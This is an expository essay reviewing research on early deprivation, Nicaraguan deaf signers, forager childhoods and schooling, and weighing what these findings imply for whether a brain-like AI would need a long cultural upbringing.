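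Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned the brains of 67 of these adoptees in their twenties, more than twenty years after they had left the orphanages. They also scanned 21 people who had been adopted within Britain as babies. The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.6 per cent smaller on average, and each additional month of deprivation was associated with a further reduction of about three cubic centimetres, or 0.27 per cent. Their IQs averaged 11 points lower, and brain size could statistically account for about half of that gap.

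The adoptees did not enter or leave the orphanages at random, so the study can't prove that deprivation shrank their brains. Families may have adopted the healthiest children first, for example. The researchers found no sign of this. The children who stayed longest had not weighed less at birth and did not carry more of the known gene variants for a small head. Brain size was also steadily smaller with each extra month in the orphanages, so differences between Romanians and Britons are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

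These adoptees ended up much closer to their comparison group than the Bucharest foster children did to theirs. They had left institutions earlier, after an average of about twelve months, and most had one permanent family afterward. But the comparison is loose, because only about two-fifths of the original adoptees contributed scans and the two projects used different tests and comparison groups.

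### Food, care and knowledge

An institution can deprive a child of food and safety, of responsive adults, and of the knowledge those adults would have passed on. Only the third is a loss of culture in Chollet's sense. If hunger, for example, caused most of the harm, the results would be weak evidence about where intelligence comes from.

Food probably doesn't explain the benefit of foster care in Bucharest. The journalist Ian Sample (2019), in *A loving family can boost children*, reported the researchers' view that the children had enough to eat before they moved. Humphreys and colleagues looked for what might link foster care to IQ at eighteen, and found two measures from the toddler years. The quality of care, which observers rated from videos, accounted for about half of the effect, and how securely the child was attached to the carer accounted for about 70 per cent. These shares overlap,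 so they can't be added together. Height, weight and head size did not account for the benefit. However, nobody assigned the quality of care at random within each group, and brighter toddlers may get warmer responses from their carers. The researchers also say they can't rule out better food or better schools.

Poor nutrition is harder to rule out in the British study, because about 69 per cent of the scanned adoptees were well below normal weight when they arrived. The team found no significant link between weight on arrival and adult brain size, but the result was close to significant in a fairly small sample, and they had no record of what the children ate. Adjusting for adult height doesn't rule it out either. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment*, a research review, warns that a child can catch up fully in height without catching up in other ways.

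Care is much harder to separate from knowledge. A foster mother who answers a toddler's babble both comforts the child and teaches it to talk. The video ratings in Bucharest combined warmth with how much the adult stimulated the child's development. At age eighteen, the clearest effect of foster care was an 11-point gain in verbal comprehension. The 6-point gain in reasoning about patterns and pictures could have been chance, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the gains really differed. We would expect a larger verbal gain if the foster families had mainly passed on words and facts, but attachment, the more emotional of the two measures, explained more of the overall effect than the rated care did.

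All of these children grew up with some culture. The staff spoke Romanian, and the children wore clothes and used spoons. Even those assigned to usual care mostly ended up in families. The trial therefore compared less care and teaching with more, whereas Chollet's claim is about having none. A better test of culture alone would be to study children who had loving families but no language they could learn, like the deaf children in Nicaragua.

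Research on animals gives some reason to think that care matters apart from culture. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) reviews experiments in which scientists separated young rats and monkeys from their mothers. The animals grew up anxious and had lasting problems with social behaviour, and some had poorer spatial memory. Monkeys that lost their mothers very early also had fewer branches on nerve cells in the front of the brain. Rats have no accumulated culture, so a loss of culture can't explain these effects.

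### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky argues that children's need for other people doesn't show how much of their intelligence comes from those people. He compares this need to an animal's need for light. An animal's visual system develops badly if the animal grows up in the dark. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed this in kittens and monkeys by covering one eye early in life. The other eye then took over part of the brain area that the covered eye would have used. But nobody concludes from this that light contains the instructions for seeing. A kitten needs something to look at, and almost any ordinary room provides enough.

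MIRI's reply explains why evolution would produce such a need. If something is present in every generation, genes that rely on it do no harm, so natural selection doesn't remove them. Yudkowsky guesses that if one child in ten had always grown up in total darkness, people would have evolved a visual system that could develop without light, perhaps by having the retina send made-up shapes to the brain. Evolution has done something similar on a small scale. In many mammals, waves of activity sweep across the retina before the eyes first open and help wire the visual system.

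Children have always grown up around other people, so human brains may have come to rely on them in the same way. If so, neglect could do great harm even if good care supplies very little information. Charles Nelson, one of the leaders of the Bucharest project, described the early brain similarly when he told New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) that it is "waiting for a set of instructions about how to develop". His description could also fit Chollet's view, though, because he doesn't say how long the instructions are.

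Several of the findings fit Yudkowsky's account. If care only supplied missing knowledge, a child who got it at three should be able to catch up with the others, and there would be no obvious reason for a smaller brain or trouble with attention twenty years later. The foster parents in Bucharest were also fairly ordinary. All had finished high school, but nearly half were single. The project trained them to build a close relationship with the child rather than to follow a course of lessons.

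The amount of language these children missed was also small by the standards of computing. At the rate Dwarkesh Patel estimates, a child would encounter about 23 million words in two years, which would take up less than 150 megabytes as plain text. Playing a recording of those words to a child in a cot would not have made up for the loss, so a child must need something that a word count leaves out, such as an adult who responds.

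The steady loss for each month in an institution fits both accounts, since it could come from missed lessons or from the brain going without an experience it relied on. The British adoptees' long recovery suggests that many children could still benefit from good care that came late, which is easier to explain if much of what they lacked was ordinary learning.

A third possibility is that chronic stress damaged the children's brains directly, which would make both sides' arguments irrelevant. Mackes and colleagues say they can't use their scans to distinguish such damage from the effects of missing experiences. If stress rather than missing experiences did the harm, a machine with no stress hormones would not need protection from it.

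Yudkowsky's reply is weaker for what children learn later. His argument works only for things that were present throughout human evolution, such as faces, voices and adults who respond. Algebra and writing are far too recent for human genes to have evolved to depend on them, and an ordinary environment isn't enough to teach them. Even with speech, a child has to hear Portuguese to learn it. For this kind of knowledge, Yudkowsky argues separately that an AI could learn from online papers and databases or work things out for itself, as a Go program did. The evidence from neglected children can't settle whether he is right.

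He also points out that engineers don't have to accept evolution's solutions. People build steel skyscrapers and cars with wheels, though no animal has steel bones or wheels. This is a good reason to doubt that every AI would need a childhood, but it is less reassuring for someone who copies the brain's learning rules to build a brain-like AI. Those rules may work properly only if a responsive adult is present at a particular stage, and the builder might not find out until the machine had developed badly. Unlike the staff of an orphanage, the builder could go back to an earlier saved copy and try again.

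The evidence from neglected children therefore supports the first premise of the hidden-input objection, that adult competence depends on upbringing. It gives much less support to the second premise, that the missing inputs are large or slow to supply. As Yudkowsky says, proving that a learner needs some experience doesn't prove that it needs a lot, or that the learning must take "three decades instead of three days".

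## Deaf children in Nicaragua who made a language

Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua grew up in hearing families and had little contact with one another. They couldn't hear Spanish, and nobody around them knew a sign language. But they usually had relatives who looked after them and gestured with them, unlike the children in Romanian orphanages.

Deaf children in this position invent gestures to use with their families, which linguists call *home sign*. *Children Creating Language* (Senghas and Coppola, 2001) describes earlier research in which such children put their gestures in regular sequences that their mothers' gestures did not follow. But a home sign system has only one full-time user, since the hearing relatives use it with the deaf person and never with each other. In Nicaragua, home sign had not grown into a full language, and *Children creating core properties of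 language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) reports that deaf Nicaraguans who were then over 45 still had none.

This changed when schools in Managua, the capital, brought deaf children together. A special-education school there started with 25 deaf pupils in the mid-1970s and took in many more from 1979. A vocational school for adolescents opened soon afterwards. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* (2024) gives 251 deaf pupils at the first school by 1983, while Senghas and Coppola give more than 400 for the schools together.

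The teachers had little success teaching lip-reading and spoken Spanish, but they let the children gesture on the buses and in the schoolyard, where the children began to settle on shared signs. Every year new pupils learned those signs from older ones, and by the mid-1980s deaf teenagers were also meeting at weekends. Ann Senghas, a psychologist who first visited in 1990, told Radiolab (2010) about children leaning out of the bus windows to sign to each other. By 2004 about 800 people used Nicaraguan Sign Language.

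The children don't seem to have copied the language's grammar from abroad. According to *From Seed to System* (2022), only a few of the earliest signers had met foreign signers, and for limited periods. Nicaraguan signers furrow their brows when they ask questions such as "who?" or "where?", as signers in many countries do. But furrowing became the dominant way to mark these questions only among children who arrived later and learned mainly from local signers, so local gestures are a likelier source than a foreign language.

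### From gesture to grammar

Researchers divide the signers into *cohorts* by the year they joined the community. The first cohort joined before 1984, the second between 1984 and 1993, and the third after that. Adults mostly keep the grammar they learned as children, so the older signers' signing is a rough record of the language's early stages.

Senghas and colleagues showed a cartoon to ten signers from each cohort, all of whom had begun signing by the age of six, and filmed them retelling it. They also filmed the gestures ten hearing Nicaraguans made while speaking Spanish. In one scene, a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a steep street. Rolling is the *manner* of the movement, and the downward direction is the *path*. The two happen at once, and hearing speakers tend to show them together, with a hand that wiggles as it moves to one side. English uses a separate word for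 each, "rolling" and "down".

| Expressions that included both manner and path (%) | Shown in one movement | Shown in separate movements |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 100 | 0 |
| First cohort | 73 | 27 |
| Second cohort | 32 | 78 |
| Third cohort | 38 | 73 |

Some rows add up to more than 100 because a signer could do both in the same expression. The signs looked much like hearing people's gestures, but the children had split them into parts. The change from the first cohort to the second looks large, but each figure averages only ten people, and the significant pairwise differences the researchers report are between the hearing speakers and the later cohorts.

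Splitting a gesture into separate signs loses information at first, because "roll, descend" could mean that the cat rolled and then went down. But a signer can combine each sign with others, as English speakers can say "walk down", "fall down" or "roll up". To show that two things happened together, signers could repeat the first sign after the second, as in "roll descend roll". They could then put that whole phrase inside another pair of signs. Four of the ten first-cohort signers used this kind of pattern, as did seven in the second cohort and six in the third, but the hearing speakers never used it in their gestures. So some of the original children were already nesting one expression inside another, with nobody to learn it from.

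A child can develop some of this structure alone. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* (2022), a research review, reports that when deaf home signers in Turkey described events with both a manner and a path of movement, they used a single combined movement for about half and showed only the path for about another third. They could separate manner from path but didn't usually sign one after the other. An abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography describes an intermediate form, in which the Turkish children made a combined gesture next to a separate one for manner or path. Researchers who re-examined the Nicaraguan recordings found the same form, mainly in the earliest signing.

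Senghas and Coppola studied a different piece of grammar and who had added it. A signer can make a sign in front of the chest or move it to one side. Moving "see" and "pay" to the same side can show that somebody saw a man and then paid that same man. Senghas and Coppola asked 24 signers to retell a cartoon and found that the first cohort used space this way 0.63 times per verb and the second 0.88 times. Both cohorts moved signs to the side for other reasons about equally often.

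The increase came from signers who had joined by the age of ten. Among those who had joined later, the two cohorts did not differ. Practice can't explain the result, since the second cohort had been signing for an average of eight years and the first for fourteen. Each of these age groups had only eight people, so ten is a rough boundary. Still, the pattern resembles Genie's, who started at thirteen and learned many words but little grammar.

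Senghas and Coppola suggest that a child may be able to create a language but lose that ability before finishing. Successive groups of children could get around this if each started from what the last one had made. That would be cumulative culture on a small scale, with most of the improvements coming from children under eleven.

### Other people's beliefs

Most children know by age four or five that people can have false beliefs. Psychologists test this by asking what a mistaken person will do. For *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave Nicaraguan signers a version of this test that needs few words. As Scientific American describes it, the signers saw pictures of two boys who put a toy under a bed. One boy left the room and the other moved the toy. The signers then chose a picture to end the story. The correct picture showed the first boy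 looking under the bed.

Pyers and Senghas also asked the signers to describe short videos, and noted who used signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know". Adults who had learned the early form of the language used few of these signs and failed the picture test. Tager-Flusberg (2011) reports in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* that everyone who passed used such signs and belonged to the younger group. When the researchers returned two years later, many of the older signers had learned signs for mental states, apparently by talking with younger signers, and they now passed the test.

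Tager-Flusberg calls this conclusive evidence that language helps cause the understanding, which goes a little too far. Nobody chose at random which adults would learn the new signs, and more time with younger signers could have separately improved their vocabulary and test scores. But the adults had already spent decades among other people, so ordinary social experience had not been enough. Tager-Flusberg also notes that nobody had tracked the signers' eyes. Toddlers who give the wrong answer in these tests often look at the right place, and the older signers might have done the same.

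Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four adult home signers, who had never joined a signing community. Instead of using stories, they let each participant make the mistake first. The participant saw plates of one, two and four cookies, chose the plate of four, and discovered that those cookies were fake. When a newcomer entered, the participant could earn a little money by predicting which plate the newcomer would call the best. The right answer was the plate of four, but all four home signers predicted the plate of two, as if the newcomer already knew about the fakes.

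They also failed a similar test with a matchbox that contained a key. But they did as well as the other groups at working out what another person could see and how an object looked from the other side of the table. They were sociable, with jobs and friends, and nothing suggested that they found other people puzzling in general.

The comparison groups make the result harder to interpret. Three of the six first-cohort signers failed the cookie test, as did four of the eight hearing adults with little or no schooling, who had spoken Spanish all their lives. A full language evidently doesn't guarantee success, and neither does school, since the first-cohort signers had spent about ten years there. The group of home signers was also very small. If each of the four had had an even chance of passing, all of them would have failed about one time in sixteen.

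Research on deaf children elsewhere makes chance a less likely explanation. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) describes studies of deaf children with hearing parents. These children often learn language several years late, and they were also late to understand false beliefs, even in tests that used as few words as possible. This fits Cecilia Heyes's view that children learn much of their mindreading from other people. It isn't strong evidence against Michael Tomasello's view, because the skills he thinks people inherit, such as sharing attention and goals, appear much earlier than an understanding of false beliefs, and the home signers seem to have had them.

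### Left and right

The first cohort never settled on a consistent way to sign "left" and "right", while the second cohort developed clearer conventions. Pyers and her colleagues tested whether this affected how well people could find things. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* describes how they hid a token in a corner of a small room with one red wall, blindfolded the signer, spun the signer around, and asked where the token was. In a second test, they turned a tabletop model of a room instead of the signer.

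The second cohort did better on both tests, although the first cohort was older, had signed for longer and had equally good memories. According to Pyers, people solve the problem by remembering something like "left of the red wall", which the older signers had no reliable way to sign. Some of their mistakes don't fit this explanation well. Young children tend to ignore the red wall but use the long and short walls, so they often choose the corner diagonally opposite the correct one. The older signers' mistakes were spread evenly over all three wrong corners. Rats use the shape of a room in similar tests, so a lack of words can't easily explain why these adults didn't.

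*Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition* (Gentner, Ozyurek and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar link among deaf children in Istanbul who used home sign. The children did not use gestures to show where one object was in relation to another, and they did worse than hearing children on a position-matching task. In both countries, people who lacked a way to talk about space could still get around well, but they had trouble when they had to keep a particular relation between objects in mind.

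### Exact numbers without number words

The clearest gap is in counting. Two Amazonian peoples, the Pirahã and the Mundurukú, have no words for exact numbers above five, and the Pirahã may have no exact number words at all. They often have trouble matching larger sets exactly. But their way of life gives them little reason to count, so their difficulty might not come from the missing words. Nicaraguan home signers also lack number words, but they live in a society full of prices, wages and banknotes.

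Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied four home signers in their twenties who did not know each other. All four earned money and could tell which of two banknotes was worth more. When they retold short cartoons to a friend or relative, they held up fingers to show how many objects the cartoon had shown. Their count was often slightly off, as when one held up nine fingers for ten sheep.

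The researchers then showed them cards and asked how many items were on each one, with no time limit. The home signers were always right for one, two and three items, but only 44 per cent of the time for larger sets. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never gone to school did well on the same cards, and so did two deaf users of American Sign Language. The experimenter explained the task to the American signers with the same gestures used for the home signers, so neither deafness nor unclear instructions is a good explanation for the home signers' errors.

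When the researchers showed each card for only a second or two, so that nobody could count, the home signers got 31 per cent of the larger sets right and the hearing Nicaraguans 34 per cent. The home signers could therefore estimate about as well as people who could count. The hearing adults did much better only when they had time to use their number words.

In other tasks, participants had to lay out as many poker chips as the experimenter had, or knock on the experimenter's fist as many times as the experimenter had knocked on theirs. For sets above three, the home signers were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the unschooled hearing adults and 94 per cent for the American signers. The home signers' answers were close to the right number on average. They sometimes matched their fingers to visible objects, which helped, but none of them raised a finger for each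 knock.

The home signers did understand that a set has an exact size, though they had no dependable way to find it. The experimenter put some objects in a box and held up that number of fingers, then either stirred the objects, removed one or doubled them. If the number stayed the same, the home signers repeated the original gesture 97 per cent of the time. They never repeated it when the number had changed, and they nearly always adjusted it in the right direction.

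A person who has memorised a list of number words in order can pair each word with one object, and the last word gives the size of the set. This turns a hard judgement about nine sheep into nine easy steps, and the person then has to remember only one word. Like any other tool, the list can be used by people who didn't invent it. A list up to twenty, with instructions, would fit on a postcard. Yet four healthy adults who handled money and could have used their fingers to count had not come up with an equivalent.

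Spaepen and colleagues say the home signers may have lacked an essential part of language, a counting list, though tally marks or an abacus might serve as well. Molly Flaherty and Ann Senghas compared thirty deaf Nicaraguans who differed in how well they could count, and found that living in a society that counts was not enough for them to track exact numbers. They also needed a memorised sequence of number symbols, though it could be unconventional. Some had learned to do so as adults, so missing this ability in childhood does not rule out learning it later.

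### Two readings of the case

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes uses Nicaraguan Sign Language to argue that brains don't learn the way language models do. Language models get most of their ability from *imitation learning*, which means training a machine to reproduce examples of what people said or did. Byrnes points out that children who never encounter a grammatical language will create one, whereas a language model trained from random settings without any grammatical sentences would not begin to write them. He therefore thinks a brain-like AI would not need human examples to copy.

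The experiments largely support him on grammar. The hearing speakers never separated manner from path in their gestures, so the children could not have copied the separation from them. Senghas and Coppola also mention a deaf child who learned American Sign Language only from parents who signed it badly, and who consistently followed rules that the parents followed only some of the time. Senghas and colleagues conclude that children tend to break wholes into parts and put the parts in sequence. They say their results conflict with accounts in which culture alone gave language these features.

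But the case is weaker evidence for a powerful general learning algorithm. People have probably used language long enough for evolution to have prepared children's brains for it. If so, the children in Managua may have had a head start that would not help them with chemistry or accounting. Senghas and Coppola say they don't try to settle whether the children's abilities are specific to language or more general. If they are specific to language, someone who found the cortex's general learning rule might still have to add whatever makes children good at grammar.

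A critic of Byrnes's argument can also point out that the children had a community, successive groups of younger pupils, and a surrounding society with schools, buses and a large stock of gestures. The linguist Daniel Everett doubts that even home sign shows much about inborn structure. When a child's gestures indicate the size and shape of things, he suggests looking first at how the child's caretakers use and arrange the objects in the house.

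The community seems to have been essential. Isolated home signers had human brains, families and many years, yet none is known to have produced a complete language. Byrnes can accept this. When answering a critic, he described the inventors as a group of children, and a group of machines would be easy to set up. There is also good evidence that successive cohorts played a role in the parts of grammar that researchers have measured, though the samples are small.

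The school probably mattered only because it brought the children together. It never taught them to sign, and sign languages have started elsewhere without a school. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* (2025) describes Cena, a new sign language that arose among people living close together in one village.

The results on number fit Byrnes's view less well, because a capable learner might have worked out exact counting alone. The home signers had good reasons to count exactly and lived in a society that counts, but they didn't pick up the method by watching. To use a culture's knowledge, a learner living in it still needs a way to receive it, and for most people that is language.

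The Nicaraguan evidence supports the hidden-input objection's claim that competence depends on culture, but it gives little reason to think the missing input would be hard to supply to a machine. Hearing adults who had never been to school could count, and some deaf adults learned to count late. The older signers who failed the false-belief test needed some new vocabulary and people to use it with. A brain-like AI that already understood language could get a list of number words in seconds. But it would first have to learn language, and the Nicaraguan children did that over years spent with other deaf children.

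### What one generation made

The first pupils created a shared vocabulary within about a decade, and some of them were separating the manner of a movement from its path and nesting one sign inside another. The separation became usual only with a second group of children, who also linked signs consistently through space and developed clearer conventions for left and right. The grammar changed very fast, in less than twenty years. Signs for thinking and knowing also became common among the younger signers, and many older adults learned them later.

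Counting appears to be different from grammar. Every known human society has a language with grammar, but the Pirahã and the Mundurukú have spoken full languages for many generations without developing words for large exact numbers. Ilya Sutskever's argument that people have a better learning algorithm depends on how well they learn recent skills such as mathematics. But the children in Managua created grammar, which is ancient, and there is no sign that a group of children would create arithmetic as quickly.

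## How long children take to learn, among foragers and in schools

Most children who can do arithmetic learned it from somebody else, during a childhood that is long even for an ape. In hunter-gatherer societies, women have their first baby at nearly 20 on average, about five years later than chimpanzees do. If people grow up slowly because they have so much to learn, a brain-like AI might need a long upbringing too, but it could do without one if childhood is long mainly because bodies take time to grow.

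### Childhood as an investment in skill

Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) argue in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* that childhood is long because the food people eat is hard to get. Chimpanzees get about 95 per cent of their diet by picking it, and most of that is ripe fruit. People in the foraging societies they compared get only about 8 per cent of their food energy that way. About 60 per cent comes from hunting, and the rest from foods they have to dig up, crack open or otherwise extract, such as roots and nuts.

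Children are bad at most kinds of foraging, so adults feed them. In the three societies with suitable records, 15-year-olds had eaten more than a quarter of the food energy they could expect to eat in a lifetime, but had obtained less than 5 per cent of what they could expect to obtain. According to the theory, feeding them for so long is worthwhile because skilled adults spend decades producing far more food than they eat.

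Kaplan's team also put the argument in mathematical form. An animal that delays having young becomes a more productive adult, but each year of delay brings a risk of dying first. The best time to stop developing and start reproducing is when

(1/*P*) × d*P*/d*t* = *μ*

where *P* is how much food an adult produces after *t* years of development, and *μ* is the yearly death rate. In other words, another year of childhood is worthwhile as long as it raises adult production by a larger percentage than the chance of dying that year. At the safest ages, about 1 per cent of foragers die each year, compared with about 3.5 per cent of chimpanzees, so a young forager can afford to wait for much smaller improvements. But *P* rises with both learning and physical growth. The equation would work just as well if young people learned nothing and only got stronger.

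The order in which people master different foods is better evidence for learning. Among the Aché of Paraguay, people gather the most fruit per day by their mid to late teens, the most honey in their late twenties and the most meat at about 35. A 20-year-old Aché hunter brought in only about a quarter as much meat per hour as a man in his prime, although he had nearly finished growing. Most young Aché men who had grown up in settlements also hunted much less successfully with traditional weapons than older men who had grown up in the forest, though Kaplan's team had not published those data. The researchers add that no anthropologist, despite being fully grown, has reported hunting as well as the people they were studying.

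Skill and strength often both matter. Aché girls were slower than women at felling palms, partly because they were weaker and partly because they couldn't tell whether a palm would reach the ground or get stuck in another tree.

### Hunters in forty places

Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020), in *The life history of human foraging*, put together the largest collection of hunting records so far, with 23,747 observations of 1,821 hunters at 40 sites. Most of the hunters were men. Nobody can observe skill directly, so the team estimated it from what people brought home, allowing for things like the length of the trip, companions, dogs and guns. They assumed that skill at age *x* follows the curve

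skill(*x*) = e^(−*mx*) × (1 − e^(−*kx*))^*b*

Here *k* is how fast a hunter improves, *m* is how fast skill declines with age, and *b* is how much the improvement term matters. Hunters improve more slowly as they get closer to the limit of what they can learn.

The average hunter's skill peaked at age 33, but he had already reached 89 per cent of that peak at 18 and didn't fall below that level until after 56. The average peak came as early as 24 among the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea, and as late as 45 among the Valley Bisa of Zambia. Some people had only half the skill of others in the same community.

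Hunting skill therefore takes over thirty years to peak, but most of the improvement comes before adulthood. Earlier work on the Aché had suggested a steeper curve. Figures for skill and for meat brought home aren't directly comparable, though, since a small gain in skill can bring in a lot more meat. More than 14,000 of the records come from the Aché, while some sites supplied fewer than ten.

The data also included very few children. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, point out that only 0.2 per cent of those observations came from anyone under ten. They collected published records on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies and found that a typical five-year-old brings in about 20 per cent as much as a 20-year-old, and a ten-year-old about half. Children reach adult levels at gathering fruit and shellfish by adolescence,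 but keep improving at hunting and digging up tubers into adulthood.

Kaplan's theory predicts the later peaks for harder foods, and Pretelli and colleagues interpret their results as support for it. They also say that children gain these skills through an "unknown combination of learning and growing". The hunting study doesn't separate learning from growth either, because its measure of improvement combines knowledge with strength and everything else that increases with age.

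Some children produce a lot of food. One six-year-old among the Hadza, who forage in northern Tanzania, reportedly collected 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day, enough to feed several people. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children*, concludes from such findings that Kaplan's model may need modifying, because people become skilled earlier and children supply more food than it assumed. The Tsimane of Bolivia, for example, had acquired most of their skills by age 20, though they rated themselves and each other as still getting better at producing food into their forties.

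### Waiting to grow

Two anthropologists tested the importance of practice more directly by paying Hadza people to show their skill at several everyday tasks. If childhood is long because these tasks take years to learn, people who missed some of those years should do worse. But children who had spent years at boarding school dug up tubers and hit archery targets as well as those who had always lived in the bush. Men and women dug equally efficiently, despite large differences in practice. Among people willing to climb a baobab tree, which is dangerous, skill didn't change with age.

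These results, published in 2002, are strong evidence that at least some foraging skills don't need a twenty-year childhood. They are much weaker evidence about hunting, because hitting a fixed target doesn't require finding an animal, which takes knowledge of tracks, seasons and behaviour. *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, a research review, describes a study of the Gidra of Papua New Guinea in which people aged 35 to 45 had four times the hunting success of teenagers and young adults, independent of strength and size. The Hadza researchers acknowledged that losing a few years of childhood might greatly harm some skill they hadn't tested.

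Childhood might also be long because people live a long time. Across mammals, the time it takes to grow up is roughly proportional to the length of adult life. If evolution favoured longer lives for another reason, such as the help that grandmothers give their grandchildren, childhood could have lengthened too. Children would still use the time to learn, but they might not need all of it. Chimpanzees can be slow to learn too. Malherbe, Samuni and colleagues (2024) report in *Protracted development of stick tool use skills extends into adulthood* that wild chimpanzees are still developing their skill with stick tools as adults.

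Children may also grow slowly because their brains use so much energy. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, used existing brain scans to estimate how much glucose the brain burns from birth to adulthood, and compared this with the energy the whole body uses at rest. The brain's consumption equalled 53 per cent of the body's resting energy use in newborn boys and 60 per cent in newborn girls, and it rose to about 66 per cent in childhood. Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the largest share of energy, and growth speeds up again as that share falls.

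That finding is a correlation, and it doesn't explain why a young brain needs so much energy. Kuzawa thinks learning is part of the reason. According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), he links the peak in energy use to the number of synapses, which is highest at about the same age, "when we learn so many of the things we need to know". If he is right, children grow slowly partly because their brains use so much energy to learn.

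Even if childhood evolved for learning, it may not have evolved for learning from other people. *A model for brain life history evolution* (González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann, 2017) simulates individuals who must survive on their own, except perhaps for a mother's care. The model still produced the main stages of human life, with brains and bodies about as large as those of ancient humans. Brains grew large when food was hard to get and success depended heavily on skill. This shows only that culture isn't necessary in the model, but it weakens any argument that a long childhood implies a large cultural inheritance.

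A machine doesn't have to grow a body or divide its glucose between body and brain, so several of these reasons for a long childhood wouldn't apply to it. But it would still need the experience. A hunter gets one result per outing, and often catches nothing. A machine that had to learn in the same forest would get feedback just as slowly, unless many copies hunted at once and shared what they learned.

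### What a year of school adds

Schools make it easier to separate the effects of learning from those of growing older. Where children must reach a certain age by a fixed date to start school, two children born a few days apart can differ by a full year of schooling. In the 1980s, the Israeli psychologists Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen used such a rule to study about 11,000 pupils in Jerusalem. On most of their twelve ability tests, a year of school improved scores more than a year of age did, and overall its effect was about twice as large. So by about age ten, much of what looks like mental growth comes from lessons.

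*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants. People who do well on tests also tend to stay in education longer, so simply comparing people with more and less education would be misleading. The paper therefore included only studies that used one of three methods to deal with this problem.

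| What the researchers compared | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |
| People who did and did not have to stay longer because the law changed | 2.1 |
| People with the same earlier test scores but different amounts of later education | 1.2 |

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in some places before others, in an order that was close to random. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes how researchers measured the effect using the test that men took at 19 on entering the army. Across more than 100,000 men, each extra year of school added about 3.7 IQ points.

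The smallest figure in the table may still be too high, because any test score is partly luck. If two people score 110 at age eleven, the one who later goes to university is more likely to have been unlucky on the day and to be more able than the score suggests. That person will probably do better on the next test, whatever they learn at university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) argues that this problem has exaggerated the benefit of higher education. The problem doesn't affect the other two methods, which rely on birthdays and laws.

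A genetic method gives a figure in the same range. Children inherit a random half of each parent's genes, so gene variants associated with longer schooling are assigned partly at random. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* uses these variants to estimate a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. But some of the variants may improve test scores directly, as well as by keeping people in school.

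Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that the gains lasted, and Medical Xpress (2018) quotes them as saying that the boost seemed to be "beneficial right across the lifespan". The evidence for this comes mainly from the two smaller estimates, because those studies include people tested in middle and old age. The studies of starting dates mostly tested children of about ten, so nobody knows how much of the five-point gain lasts.

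The studies measure the effect of one more year of school on people who were already getting several. The first few years could matter much more or much less than the average, so we can't work out what an unschooled person would lose by multiplying these numbers by twelve years of school, which would give 25 or even 60 points.

### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this to *general ability*. If school raises general ability, pupils should get better at thinking and learning even in subjects they haven't been taught. If it only improves particular skills, such as vocabulary or mental arithmetic, they may just do better on tests that use those skills. The same question applies to a machine, whose upbringing might improve how well it learns or only add to what it knows.

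Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found gains on every broad type of test they looked at. Education might produce such gains by raising general ability or by improving several skills separately. Ritchie, Bates and Deary compared these explanations using data from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at eleven and took ten more tests at about 70. After allowing for the childhood scores, a model in which education improved specific skills fitted the results better than one in which it worked through general ability.

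Swedish evidence is similar. In a 2015 paper, Magnus Carlsson and colleagues studied about 128,000 young men whom the army had tested at around age 18. The test dates were nearly random, so some men had spent more days in school than others before being tested. Ten more school days raised scores for vocabulary and technical knowledge by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, or nearly three IQ points for a full school year. The extra days did not raise scores on logic and spatial puzzles.

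That is good evidence about late adolescence, but by then these men had already had more than ten years of practice at tests and puzzles. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020), a review, suggests that school could also improve reasoning and memory by teaching better strategies, making heavier demands on working memory than a job would, or changing the brain through stimulation. Current evidence suggests that school mostly adds skills and knowledge, at least for older pupils. It is not yet known whether the first years of school have a more general effect.

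School also takes less time than it seems. Twelve years of six-hour days, 180 days a year, come to about 13,000 hours. A machine running day and night could get through all of it in about eighteen months, even without speeding up its training.

### White bears and other planets

Almost everyone in these studies went to school for years, but the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied people who had never been. In 1931 and 1932 he visited remote parts of Central Asia, mainly Uzbekistan, where the government had begun to open schools and collective farms. He told villagers that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are.

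Many of the unschooled villagers wouldn't answer, saying that they had never been there or that he should ask someone who had. People with only a year or two of schooling usually gave the expected answer straight away. Luria concluded that schooling and the new way of life had changed how people reasoned. But the schooled villagers were also younger on average and more used to collective work and official questions, so he couldn't show that school had made the difference.

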